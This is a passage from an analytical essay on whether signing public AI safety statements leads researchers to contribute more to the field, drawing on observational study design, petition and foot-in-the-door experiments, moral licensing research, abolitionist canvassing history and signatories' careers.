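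Professional ties are most plausible as an explanation for the first 70 or so signatories of the 2015 letter, many of whom belonged to the same small research community. They are a much less plausible explanation for the more than 70,000 people who have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, since few of them can have received a grant or a job from the field's donors. The early signatories' later work in AI safety is also more likely to depend on professional ties, because established researchers already know the people who hire and fund others in the field.

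## How to separate the effect of signing from earlier involvement

To find out whether signatories contribute more, researchers would need to follow a large group of people, only some of whom sign a statement, and compare signatories with non-signatories who had done similar amounts of safety work beforehand. No published study appears to have done this for an AI statement. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews about the pause letter came closest, but they included only signatories, so there was no comparison group.

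Medical researchers face the same problem when they use patient records to study a drug, because the patients who took it differ from those who did not. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to describe the randomised trial that would answer their question, then copy its design as closely as the records allow. Most of this advice also applies to studies of signing.

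### Designing the study

Researchers should fix the population before the statement appears, using a rule that has nothing to do with signing. They could take everyone who published at a leading AI conference the year before, much as AI Impacts did for its survey. *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) used a looser rule to compare 1,372 climate researchers. According to PRI, a network of investors, some were found through published papers and others through signatures on public statements. In an AI study built that way, some signatories would be included only because they had signed, while most non-signatories would have had to publish something, so the two groups would differ before anyone looked at their later work.

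The study should also leave out people who have signed an earlier statement. Hansford and colleagues describe a study in which women on hormone therapy seemed to have less heart disease than other women. Many had been taking it for some time, and women it had harmed were less likely to still be in the group. When other researchers used the same data to compare women just starting therapy with women not starting it, the risk was higher with therapy, as a randomised trial had also found. Similarly, long-standing signatories are the people whose interest has lasted. Leaving them out would exclude many established safety researchers, and the results would apply only to first-time signatories.

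The next job is to match people to the names on the statement, and later to papers, jobs and testimony. Small differences between records make this difficult:

- AI Watch, a database of people in AI safety that Issa Rice developed, has a Ben Weinstein-Raun at three organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a Benjamin Weinstein-Raun at a fourth, Palisade Research.
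- Dawn Song was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) under the University of California, Berkeley, but signed *Pacing the Frontier* under Meta.
- *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) thanks a "Jeffrey Laddish", almost certainly Jeffrey Ladish.

A program that required identical names and employers would miss all three, so someone has to check doubtful cases by hand, which is slow. *Links to source documents*, a page by a co-author of the climate study, explains that the longest lists of signatories were impractical to match with publication records. To save time, it would be better to trace a random sample of the population than to skip long lists or trace only famous people.

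Researchers then code each person's prior involvement from records that predate the statement. A simple version records whether the person made any active contribution in the previous three years. A better version uses the grades from low to high effort, because a person who runs a safety team and a person who once testified differ greatly in how likely they are to contribute later.

Follow-up should start when the study establishes who is eligible and who has signed. This is harder for statements that stay open for signatures. For example, a researcher might take a safety job three months after publication and sign three months after that. If follow-up starts at publication and anyone who ever signs counts as a signatory, the study will attribute the job to a signature that came later.

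Mistakes of this kind can greatly distort results. One analysis of patient records suggested that long-term statin users had much lower odds of lung cancer than non-users (an odds ratio of 0.23, where 1 means no difference). It used later information to decide who was a long-term user, and it included people who were already taking statins. According to Hansford and colleagues, other researchers then ran a series of comparisons between people who did and didn't start statins, and found no effect on cancer (a hazard ratio of 1.02).

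A study of signatories could apply that method separately to each week. It would compare people who signed that week with eligible people who had not yet signed, count only what each person did afterwards, and pool the results across weeks. This requires signing dates or regularly saved copies of the list.

The estimated effect also depends on the length of follow-up. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of antibiotics for elderly plague patients, which might cut deaths by 95% over one year but not at all over 100 years, since everyone would be dead by then. If signing only led people to take safety jobs sooner than they otherwise would have, a one-year study would show an effect and a ten-year study might not. Five years would be a sensible main follow-up period, with results also reported at one and three years.

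Finally, coders grade what each person did during follow-up without knowing who signed, because a coder who knows that someone signed might count a borderline blog post as safety research. Before grading starts, a colleague should delete mentions of the statement from CVs and biographies. People the coders cannot trace should stay in the study, with results calculated under different assumptions about what they did, because dropping them would leave mainly people with visible careers.

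Readers also need enough detail to check these choices. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, recommend the TARGET reporting guideline for this purpose. They note that 70% of 200 sampled drug studies had at least one bias that came from how the investigators designed the study.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In a population of 10,000 researchers, 1,000 are already active in AI safety when a statement appears, and 400 of them sign. Of the other 9,000, 180 sign.

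| Group | People | Later contributors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already active, signed | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Already active, did not sign | 600 | 450 | 75% |
| Not active before, signed | 180 | 18 | 10% |
| Not active before, did not sign | 8,820 | 441 | 5% |
| **All signatories** | 580 | 338 | 58.3% |
| **All non-signatories** | 9,420 | 891 | 9.5% |

Overall, signatories are 6.2 times as likely as non-signatories to contribute later (58.3% compared with 9.5%; the ratio uses unrounded figures). This ratio can help predict whether someone will contribute when all that is known about them is whether they signed. But 69% of signatories were already active, compared with 6% of non-signatories, and active people mostly continue whether or not they sign.

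Among people who were already active, the ratio is only 1.07 (80 ÷ 75), so learning that an established safety researcher has signed should barely change what we expect from them. Among newcomers, the ratio is 2, so a signature is more informative, although nine in ten newcomers who sign still do not contribute. The 18 who sign and contribute are only 4% of the 459 newcomers who contribute.

To get a single comparison, researchers can weight the two levels of prior involvement by their shares of the whole population. They calculate this separately for signatories and non-signatories:

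adjusted rate = Σ (contribution rate at level *l*) × (share of the population at level *l*)

Here *l* is the level of prior involvement, and Σ means adding up the results for all levels. In the example, 10% of the population was already active and 90% was not, so the adjusted rates are:

- Signatories: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%
- Non-signatories: 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 5% = 12%

If people who were already active were as common in each group as in the whole population, 17% of signatories and 12% of non-signatories would contribute later. This adjustment shrinks the gap from about 49 percentage points to 5, so prior involvement accounts for about nine-tenths of the original gap. The ratio between the two rates falls from 6.2 to 1.4.

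*Causal Inference* applies the same formula to 20 heart patients. Those who received a transplant died 1.26 times as often as those who did not, but patients in critical condition were more likely to receive one. After adjustment for condition, the risk of death was 50% with or without a transplant.

Researchers can also choose a different reference group, as UC Davis' *Standardization and the Parametric G-Formula* explains. If the 580 signatories had contributed at the same rates as non-signatories with the same prior involvement, 309 of them (53.3%) would have contributed instead of 338 (58.3%). The gap is again 5 points, but the ratio is now 1.09. One could truthfully report that signatories were 42% or 9% more likely to contribute, depending on the reference group, so it is safer to report the rates themselves.

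Even a study this large would leave a lot of uncertainty. Only 18 of the new signatories contributed, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2 runs from about 1.3 to 3.1. Among people who were already active, the interval for the 5-point gap just includes zero.

### What still distorts the comparison

The adjusted gap measures the effect of signing only if, among people with the same prior involvement, signatories and non-signatories would have contributed at equal rates had nobody signed. This is unlikely, mainly because worry about AI can lead people both to sign and to contribute.

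Suppose that 900 of the 9,000 newcomers in the example are very worried about AI, that 24% of the very worried later contribute, compared with 3% of the rest, and that signing makes no difference to either group. If 60 of the 180 new signatories are very worried, their contribution rate will be 10% (⅓ × 24% + ⅔ × 3%). The rate for non-signatories will be 5%, because only 840 of the 8,820 are very worried. Worry alone would then explain why new signatories contribute at twice the rate of non-signatories.

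The best way to separate the two is to survey everyone before they decide whether to sign, then compare signers with non-signers who had similar concerns. The survey could reuse questions that Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories, such as whether a moratorium was necessary and whether unintentionally misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use.

Researchers could also compare signatories with people who signed an unrelated letter at about the same time, such as one about research funding. Both groups would be willing to sign public letters, so this willingness could not explain a difference in their later safety work. Similarly, Hansford and colleagues point out that comparing two drugs may produce more similar groups of patients than comparing a drug with no treatment.

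Name-matching errors usually make the two groups look more alike. Because few people sign, even a low error rate matters. Suppose that 60 of the 8,820 newcomers who did not sign share a name with a signatory from outside the population, and the study wrongly counts them as signatories. The error rate is only 0.7%, but a quarter of the 240 apparent signatories would not have signed, and the group's measured contribution rate would fall from 10% to 8.75%.

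A correct match can also mislead if the signature is old. One researcher complained that the climate study had misclassified him by using a statement he signed in 1992. The study team replied on the blog RealClimate that having one of the 1,372 people in both groups would hardly affect the statistics. For AI, the safest course is to study one statement at a time and count only what people do after signing it.

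Fame, by contrast, makes contributions easier to find, because journalists and organisations publicise what well-known people do. Suppose 10% of both signatories and non-signatories contribute, but coders find 90% of the signatories' contributions and only 45% of the others'. The recorded rates would be 9% and 4.5%, again a ratio of 2 without any real difference. Researchers can reduce this bias by searching the same sources for everyone and comparing people who were equally well known beforehand. *Citation impact and social media visibility* (Ioannidis, 2022) measured both citations and social media presence for the key signatories of two rival statements on COVID-19 strategy. A study of an AI safety statement could use similar measures, taken before the statement came out.

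The field's growth mainly distorts comparisons over time. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If a group of signatories had 40 contributors in 2022 and 110 in 2025, it would only have kept pace with the field. Comparing signatories with non-signatories over the same years removes growth that affects both groups equally, but not growth that favours signatories, such as new safety jobs at companies where many of them already work.

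These estimates are rough. One commenter pointed out that they count only people who work at AI safety organisations, and so miss many academics who do safety research elsewhere. The list of technical organisations also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

### Designs that could show cause

Organisers could test whether signing leads to later contribution by inviting people in random order. They might list 1,000 suitable people, invite a random half before publication, and invite the rest only after follow-up has ended. The two halves would be alike on average, even in ways nobody had measured. Researchers would compare everyone in one half with everyone in the other, including people who declined and people who signed through a public form. Comparing only signers with non-signers would mix the effect of signing with the differences that led some people to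 sign.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the invited half sign, as do 5% of the other half, who find the public form themselves. Later, 12% of the invited half contribute, compared with 10.6% of the other half. Being invited raised the signing rate by 35 points and the contribution rate by 1.4 points, so

effect of signing = 1.4 ÷ 0.35 = 4 percentage points.

This estimate applies to people who sign only if invited. It also relies on the invitation affecting later contribution only by getting people to sign, but reading the text might prompt someone to act even if they decline to sign it. Organisers could avoid this problem by sending the text to both halves and asking only one half to sign.

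A bigger obstacle is the number of people needed. With 500 in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 1.4 points about half the time. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, far more than organisers are likely to approach privately. A campaign group with a large mailing list could reach that many. Organisers may also be unwilling to launch a statement without half of the prominent people they hoped to include.

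Organisers who do not want to randomise can still help by keeping their invitation records, so that researchers can compare signatories with people who declined. But some people may decline for reasons such as already speaking publicly, so the two groups could differ later even if signing had no effect. Studying people who missed the chance by accident, perhaps because the invitation went to an old email address, would be more informative, though there would probably be very few of them.

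Researchers can compare trends before and after signing without the organisers' help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the share of signatories who contribute each year rises from 10% before the statement to 16% after it, while the share among similar non-signatories rises from 8% to 12%. The signatories' share rises by 2 percentage points more (6 − 4), which is the effect of signing if both shares would otherwise have risen equally. Several years of earlier data would help to test that assumption. If the gap was already widening before the statement, growing concern about AI would be a more likely explanation than signing. Even a sudden jump after the statement would not prove that signing caused it, because an alarming new AI model could lead people both to sign and to change jobs.

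Looking at signatories alone would be much weaker. *Causal Inference* sets out three conditions for measuring an effect by comparing the same person at two times:

1. Effects from the first period do not carry over into the second.
2. The treatment has the same effect in both periods.
3. Without the treatment, the person's outcome would be the same in both periods.

First-time signatories have no earlier signature whose effects could carry over. But the third condition is implausible because the field almost tripled in size in three years, so many people would have become more likely to contribute even without signing.

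### What data exist

Public lists of signatories give names and often employers, but they do not show who was invited to sign and often omit the dates of signing. Researchers could check whether their results also hold for the signatures marked as verified in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016), although those signatories may be better known than the rest.

Publication records have dates and cover many researchers, and databases such as Scopus, which Ioannidis used, also track citations. But these records contain little about campaigners or about company staff who rarely publish. Publication dates can also mislead, because a paper that appears two months after someone signs probably reports work that began before they signed.

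Contributor lists from major reports fill some of the gaps. The 2026 Singapore Consensus and the *International AI Safety Report* both name people from universities, companies and public bodies. Matching those names to earlier statements would be fairly quick. But the lists do not show how much work each person did, and people may have been invited because they were already prominent.

AI Watch has the broadest coverage of careers, with 9,061 positions from 1986 onwards. Anyone can download its data from GitHub, in riceissa's *AI Watch and Org Watch*. It would be a useful starting point for coding prior involvement, but it has serious gaps:

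- **Dates:** 1,109 positions (12%) have no start date and 6,172 (68%) have no end date, although some of the latter are probably jobs that people still hold.
- **Coverage:** AI Watch acknowledges that it lacks many independent researchers, former staff and interns. It also leaves out funders, so it would miss many contributions made through donations.
- **Type of work:** about 90% of positions have no category for how they relate to AI safety. If Rice cannot tell who works on safety at an organisation that is trying to build human-level AI, he adds everyone he finds there. OpenAI alone has 363 people in the database, many of whom may never have done safety work.
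- **Selection:** Rice takes into account how often a person's name comes up in online discussions. Signing a prominent statement could therefore make someone more likely to appear in the database.
- **Removals:** some people who move to another field can ask Vipul Naik, who funds the site, to delete their information, which would make it harder to find signatories who left.

The website gives its last update as June 2024, and it lists only 32 positions that started that year, compared with 534 for 2023. The underlying files may be more recent, since ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records a change in January 2026. The database is still much better suited to a study of the 2015 letter than to a study of the 2025 and 2026 statements. It contains 359 positions that started in 2015 and 627 that started in 2016. The field was growing anyway and new organisations were hiring, so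 this 75% rise is not evidence that the letter worked.

Data on people's opinions before they signed are the hardest to find. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reported a survey of experts in May 2023, the same month as the Statement on AI Risk. Many participants allowed the researchers to publish their names, but 18 did not. If the participants consented, their individual answers could be used to measure their concern before that statement. The answers would be less useful for the pause letter, which came out in March and may already have influenced their views.

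Information on professional ties is also incomplete. For the *AI Civil Society Database*, Bernholz and Blake collected data on organisations at Stanford to test whether a small, closely connected group of people was behind hundreds of new groups working on "trustworthy" or "safe" AI. The database, which they share with researchers on request, could help identify signatories linked through the same organisations, but researchers would still need to find out when each person joined and what they did there.

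## What petitions and pledges in other fields led to

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, and several have used a petition as the small request. Their experiments can isolate the effect of signing, but most last no more than a few weeks. Historians and survey researchers have studied longer periods and more demanding acts, but they could not randomly assign people to sign.

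### Small requests and larger ones

Freedman and Fraser reported the best-known experiments in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked eight questions about household soaps. Three days later they asked the same women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify the products there. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed to the visit, compared with 22% of women who were asked only about the visit.

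Two other groups helped to explain the difference. In one, women agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, and 33% later agreed to the visit. In the other, women only heard about the survey, and 28% agreed to the visit. Carrying out the small task therefore seemed to matter more than agreeing to it or talking to the caller.

In the second experiment, researchers asked residents to display a small sign or sign a petition. The sign or petition was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, someone else asked them to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn.

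| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |

People in the petition groups were nearly three times as likely to agree as people who had received no earlier request. The petition's topic, driving or scenery, made no difference, so a wish to stay consistent on one issue cannot be the whole explanation. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

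Each group in the second experiment had only about 20 to 25 people, so the 48% rate is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way. Both experiments also measured whether people agreed to the large request, and agreeing is easier than living with an ugly sign.

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and later studies mostly found it to be much smaller. Beaman, Cole and colleagues combined the existing experiments in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and judged the effect weak at best. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

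### Signing a petition, then giving money

A survey of 2,000 American adults by Georgetown University and the public relations firm Ogilvy found that people who took part in low-effort online activism were twice as likely to volunteer as people who did not. *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (Lee and Hsieh, 2013) points out that such a survey cannot show whether online activism leads to volunteering or whether civic-minded people do both.

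Lee and Hsieh ran an experiment with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Soon after a mass shooting at a Colorado cinema in 2012, the White House petition site carried one petition for a ban on assault rifles and another against it. Participants registered on the site and read the petition that matched their view. The researchers then invited about two-thirds of them, chosen at random, to sign it.

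Each participant had a one in ten chance of a $5 bonus and could promise some or all of it to charity. The charity was a campaign group on their side of the gun debate for half of them and an education charity for the other half. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 759 participants. Of the 529 invited to sign, 329 (62%) did.

| Group | Gave to the related campaign group | Gave to the unrelated education charity |
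|---|---|---|
| Invited and signed | 62.9% (107 of 170) | 63.5% (101 of 159) |
| Invited but did not sign | 41.7% (40 of 96) | 54.8% (57 of 104) |
| **Everyone invited** | 55.3% (147 of 266) | 60.1% (158 of 263) |
| **Not invited** | 46.5% (53 of 114) | 58.6% (68 of 116) |

Lee and Hsieh compared people who signed with people who were not invited to sign, and concluded that signing made people more likely to donate to the related group. Signers had 1.9 times the odds of donating, after adjusting for age, gender, education, past donations and attitudes. Signers who donated did not give significantly more than other donors.

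This comparison still mixes the effect of signing with selection, because the invited people chose whether to sign. Comparing the two rows in bold is a fairer test, because people were assigned to them at random. The gap between them is 9 percentage points for the related group, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 20, so it could be due to chance.

About 64% of the people in the invited group signed, so the same calculation as for a randomised invitation to an AI statement gives

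effect of signing = 8.8 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 14 percentage points.

The interval for that estimate runs from about −3 to 31. The estimate assumes that the invitation did not affect people who declined it. The raw gap between people who signed and people who declined was 21 points. Some of that gap is probably due to selection, but the experiment was too small to determine how much.

The result is clearer for the amounts promised. Across both charities, people invited to sign promised an average of $1.25, compared with $0.98 for the others, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Inviting people to sign a petition therefore did not make them less generous overall, contrary to what critics of online activism had feared.

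The experiment gives less reason to expect that signing leads to more demanding action. Before the donation, participants rated how likely they were to take ten kinds of civic action in the future. Signing raised only their intentions to sign more petitions and to write to the government, with no detectable effect on intentions to volunteer, attend a community meeting or join a protest. Under the definition of active contribution for AI safety, signing another petition does not count, and writing to the government would count for very little.

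By contrast, NTU Singapore's *Signing online petitions dampens donations* reports that people who had signed an online petition were half as likely to donate as those who had not. In the experiment, held in Singapore, participants decided how much of a S$10 payment to give to the cause they cared about most.

The amounts at stake may explain part of the disagreement. The American participants were deciding about a bonus averaging 50 cents, while the S$10 in the Singapore experiment is worth around US$7. Lee and Hsieh suspected that a good deed may reduce later giving only when the later act requires a large enough sacrifice to tempt people to avoid it. If so, the Singapore result is the more relevant warning for AI statements, because changing careers is a much larger sacrifice than either donation. The experiments also differed in country, causes and procedure, any of which could help explain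 the disagreement.

### Moral licensing

The theory behind the Singapore result is moral licensing, in which people feel that a good act excuses them from another one later. Lee and Hsieh describe two versions:

- **Moral credit:** people earn credit by doing good and spend it on a choice they know to be worse.
- **Changed meaning:** people take their good act as proof that they are moral, so a later lapse no longer seems to say much about them.

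Moral cleansing is the reverse, in which people try to make up for a bad act or an omission by doing something good.

Several early experiments seemed to support both ideas. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked people to write about themselves using either flattering or unflattering words, and then to donate part of their payment. People who used flattering words gave the least, and those who used unflattering words gave the most. In another experiment, people who bought environmentally friendly products were more likely to lie or steal for money afterwards.

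These findings have not held up well. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the work by Sachdeva and her co-authors and did not find the effect (*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, 2014). A year later, three of the same researchers combined 91 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* and found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who has not just done a good deed would behave better than one who has in about 59% of pairs, where 50% would mean no effect.

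Even that figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* One method lowered the estimate to 0.18, and another to roughly zero.

Lee and Hsieh found no licensing but reported some moral cleansing. Among people who gave to the education charity, those who had declined to sign the petition gave an average of $2.58, compared with $1.99 among people the researchers had not invited to sign. When people who gave nothing are included, those who declined gave an average of about $1.41 and those who signed gave about $1.43. Guilt therefore seems an unlikely explanation, since the signers had nothing to feel guilty about and gave about as much.

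Licensing also seems less likely when the second act clearly serves the same cause as the first. Someone who signs a petition against assault rifles may feel like a hypocrite if they then refuse to help a gun-control group, but they could refuse to help a reading charity without that discomfort. By this reasoning, people who sign an AI safety statement should be more likely to feel excused from helping an unrelated good cause than from doing AI safety work.

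### Public and private support

Whether other people can see a small act of support may affect later helping more than whether the act happens at all. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) distinguishes two motives for helping after such an act: to look good to others, and to be consistent with one's own values. A public act partly satisfies the first motive, while a private one cannot and may instead make people think about what they believe.

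One of their experiments used poppies, which Canadians wear to honour war veterans. On a university campus, the researchers gave some people a poppy to wear, gave others one privately, and gave a third group none. They then asked for a donation to veterans. People who received the poppy privately gave more than twice as much on average as those who wore it, and those who wore it gave little more than those who received none.

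Kristofferson and colleagues also found that the difference depended on how closely people's values matched the cause and how connected they felt to it. AI safety statements are public by design, so the difference seems a bad sign for later contribution. It is more worrying for celebrities, or for executives who mainly want to be seen as concerned, than for safety researchers, who are already closely connected to the cause.

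Later work on licensing supports the same conclusion. Rotella and colleagues combined the experiments again in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* and found that licensing was stronger when other people could see the good act. This may help explain why earlier results varied so much, since only some experiments gave participants an audience.

Comparing anonymous and named signatories of AI statements would not settle whether signing publicly affects later help. Employees mostly hide their names because they fear the consequences of signing, whereas the people who received a poppy in private did so by chance. An organiser could run a cleaner test by randomly choosing which signatories' names to display on the first day and which to display a few months later, and asking everyone for further help in between.

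### Sympathisers who do not act

Many more people support a cause than do anything for it. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema documented this in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), for which they interviewed residents of a Dutch town before and after a 1983 demonstration against nuclear missiles. About three-quarters of those interviewed sympathised with the demonstration, but only about 4% went. Some had never received an appeal to take part, and most of those who had were not motivated to go. Others meant to go, but practical obstacles stopped them.

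Their 1994 study examined a petition against the missiles and found that sympathisers with more connections were less likely to drop out. Dropping out meant not signing, so the study is better evidence about who signs than about what people do afterwards.

Online petition sites let researchers follow far more signatories. Huang, Suh and colleagues (2015) studied Change.org users in *How Activists Are Both Born and Made* and concluded that the most active users differ from others at the start and also change as they take part. However, a petition site's records mainly show further petitioning, and an enthusiastic user might never do anything more demanding. The equivalent for AI signatories would be to count how many more statements each person signed.

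Scientists worried about climate change are a closer parallel to AI researchers. Fabian Dablander and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 researchers from all disciplines and found that 83% were at least "quite a bit" worried about climate change (University of Amsterdam, 2024). The figures in *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* show that far fewer had acted on it, although many said they were willing to.

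| Action | Willing | Already done |
|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 58% | 29% |
| Legal protest | 47% | 23% |
| Civil disobedience | 45% | 10% |

At most half of those willing to engage in advocacy had done so, compared with at most 22% for civil disobedience. The gap between willingness and action was widest for civil disobedience, which carried the greatest legal risk. These figures are upper limits because some people who had acted may no longer have been willing.

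The survey probably overstates how many scientists have taken part in climate advocacy. The team emailed more than 250,000 academics, and under 4% replied. Those who already cared about climate change had more reason to answer. If none of the non-respondents had ever taken part, the true rate would be about 1%. It is surely higher than that, but 29% is better read as the rate among people interested enough to respond.

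Dablander and colleagues proposed that scientists first become willing to act and then act. In their model, the barriers to becoming willing are mainly intellectual, such as doubting that activism works, not identifying with activists, or fearing for their credibility. Scientists who are willing may still not act, mainly because of practical barriers such as a lack of time, skills or opportunities, or not knowing any groups to join.

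If this model is right, signing a statement is evidence that someone has passed much of the first stage, but little evidence about the second. If two researchers signed with equal conviction, the one with a flexible job and a friend at a policy organisation would be much more likely to contribute later. Freedom Summer is consistent with the model, since applicants' ties were a better predictor of who went than their beliefs were. *Actions speak louder than words* also identifies not knowing anyone involved in climate activism as a key barrier, especially to protesting.

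The survey measured past behaviour, opinions and obstacles at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. A scientist who never protests may blame a lack of time when the real reason is a lack of interest. Scientists who protest will soon meet other activists, which would make it look as though knowing activists had led them to protest.

Professional knowledge is also associated with action. *Climate Actions by Climate and Non-Climate Researchers* (2024), which used responses from 9,220 people in 115 countries, found that climate researchers reported considerably more advocacy and activism than researchers in other fields. On average, they had taken part in about twice as many kinds of civic action. Their expertise may have alarmed them, or people who were already alarmed may have chosen to study the climate.

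### Collecting signatures

The strongest historical evidence that petitions can produce activists comes from people who collected signatures. In 1837 the American abolitionist Angelina Grimké told women that signing an antislavery society's constitution was "a very little thing". She wanted them to inform others about slavery and circulate petitions.

Carpenter and Moore (2014), in *When Canvassers Became Activists*, studied 8,647 petitions about slavery that Americans sent to the House of Representatives between 1833 and 1845. They wanted to know how well women did as canvassers, who take a petition door to door or organise others to do so. They counted a petition as circulated by women if only women had signed it, because men of the period generally thought it beneath them to collect women's signatures.

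Petitions that women took to other women averaged 76 more names than other petitions from the same place in the same two-year Congress. The other petitions averaged 85 names, so this was an increase of about 90%.

Carpenter and Moore argue that canvassing prepared women for later activism in three ways:

1. **Persuasion:** canvassers had to explain their case, listen to objections and be patient with people who disagreed.
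2. **Contacts:** they met other women with similar views and learned that they were not alone.
3. **Organisation:** they arranged printing, planned routes, coordinated helpers and counted names.

A person who only signs gets little of this practice. Canvassing also took courage, because women could not vote, many people thought they had no place in politics, and opponents of abolition sometimes turned violent. From 1836 the House set aside antislavery petitions without debating them, so the canvassers had little hope of quick success.

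Key signers of the Seneca Falls Declaration of 1848, usually seen as the start of the American women's rights movement, had canvassed for antislavery petitions a decade earlier. Carpenter and Moore examined a historian's list of 284 abolitionists who remained politically active after the Civil War. Women on the list were four times as likely as men to be identifiable as antislavery canvassers.

That last figure doesn't measure how many canvassers gave up politics, because the list includes only people who stayed active. If, for example, 40 of 50 later leaders had once canvassed, but 2,000 women had canvassed in all, only 2% of the canvassers would have become leaders. A study that started from today's leading AI safety advocates and checked which of them had signed the 2015 letter would have the same problem. Even if all of them had signed, most of the letter's signatories might have done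 nothing further.

The difference between women and men has another explanation. Men could enter politics through parties and elections, while petitioning was one of the few routes open to women. A woman who became a leading activist was therefore more likely than a man to have started as a canvasser, whether or not canvassing had changed her.

Even so, prior involvement is a less obvious explanation here than for many AI signatories, because most of these women were new to national politics and some canvassers were only 11 to 14 years old. Confidence or religious conviction might still have led the same girls both to collect signatures and to campaign as adults, so the evidence makes a training effect plausible but doesn't prove it.

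Carpenter and Moore matched careers to the first name on each petition, which usually belonged to the main canvasser. Other records confirmed this in at least 20 cases, and they found none that contradicted it. But they could not identify helpers further down the list, and their data left out many petitions to state legislatures. Both gaps would tend to make them undercount the later activists who had canvassed.

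Carpenter, Popp and colleagues found in *Suffrage Petitioning as Formative Practice* that once American women could vote, their turnout was higher in states where suffrage petitioning had been more common, after controlling for a range of political, organisational and demographic differences. Because the study compared states rather than individuals, it does not show that the women who had petitioned were the ones who voted. States with strong women's organisations might have had both more petitions and higher turnout among women.

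A petition can also lead to further work without changing how its signatories think. Carpenter (2016) argues in *Recruitment by Petition* that a list of names shows organisers who sympathises with their cause and where to find them. Even if the petition fails, organisers can return to the signatories and ask them to do more, which helps explain why people keep petitioning governments that ignore them.

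### What applies to experts

The foot-in-the-door experiments always include a second request, made in another phone call or a visit about the sign. People who sign an AI statement may never hear from the organisers again, in which case there is no larger request that signing could make them more likely to accept. Organisers who verify signatures by email can contact the people who signed. If they later offer some signatories a specific task, such as briefing a legislator, the response could be good evidence of how useful the list is for recruitment, but not of the effect of signing.

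An expert's signature also has consequences that these experiments did not reproduce. Journalists may ask the expert for interviews, legislative staff may search the list for witnesses, and colleagues may expect an explanation. Any of these could lead to a later contribution even if signing did not change the expert's views. Employees might instead face a hostile manager or lose a promotion, which could discourage further action or push them to leave for a safety organisation. Participants in Lee and Hsieh's experiment rated the risk of signing at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they did not sign in front of their employer.

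The effect of signing also depends on the size of the later commitment. Signing a gun petition may have made people slightly more likely to give up part of a small bonus, but it had no detectable effect on their intention to protest. Signing an AI statement is unlikely to have a large average effect on whether people change careers. It could more plausibly affect contributions that take little effort, such as giving testimony when asked. Licensing could counteract this, but the evidence for licensing is weak, especially when both acts serve the same cause.

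The results for canvassers apply best to the few people who write AI statements or recruit colleagues to sign. Employees who passed *Pacing the Frontier* on to colleagues, for example, got some practice persuading people and may have built new ties between companies. Carpenter and Moore doubt that electronic petitions train people the way door-to-door canvassing did, because signatures arrive through central mailing systems with much less personal persuasion.

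AI researchers also have many more ways to get involved than women had in the 1830s. They can publish, change jobs, advise officials or start organisations, and many already had experience of organising when a statement first reached them. They would probably learn less from recruiting signatories than a teenager who had never spoken in public learned from canvassing. A junior engineer who had never asked a colleague to take a political position might learn more.

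## What researchers and executives did after signing

The best-known signatories have public careers, so outsiders can check what they did before and after they signed. Some had worked on AI safety for years, and others took it up around the time they signed. Several run or helped found companies that build the kind of system they warned about.

The table covers nine of these people and counts only public acts. "Before" and "after" refer to the first statement each person signed in 2023, except for Stuart Russell, for whom they refer to the 2015 letter. "In dispute" marks people who lead or co-founded a frontier AI company, because critics see leading or co-founding one as acting against what they signed.

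| Person | Before signing | After signing | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Co-wrote a newspaper warning about advanced AI (May 2014) | Founded a research centre (2016); published *Human Compatible* (2019); testified to the US Senate (July 2023) | Already active |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google and spoke out (May 2023) | Kept warning in public, including in his Nobel banquet speech (December 2024) | Newly active in 2023, shortly before signing |
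| Yoshua Bengio | Mainly research on neural networks | Testified to the Senate (July 2023); chaired the International AI Safety Report (from November 2023); launched LawZero (June 2025) | Newly active |
| Elon Musk | Gave $10 million for safety research (January 2015); co-founded OpenAI (December 2015); registered xAI (March 2023) | Launched xAI (July 2023) and its first model (November 2023) | In dispute |
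| Igor Babuschkin | Research at DeepMind and OpenAI | Helped to build xAI; left to fund safety research and start-ups (August 2025) | In dispute |
| Yuhuai Wu | Research at Google | Helped to build xAI | In dispute |
| Sam Altman | Co-founded OpenAI (December 2015); proposed licensing to the Senate (May 2023) | Led OpenAI; discussed slowing AI development with White House officials (by July 2026) | In dispute |
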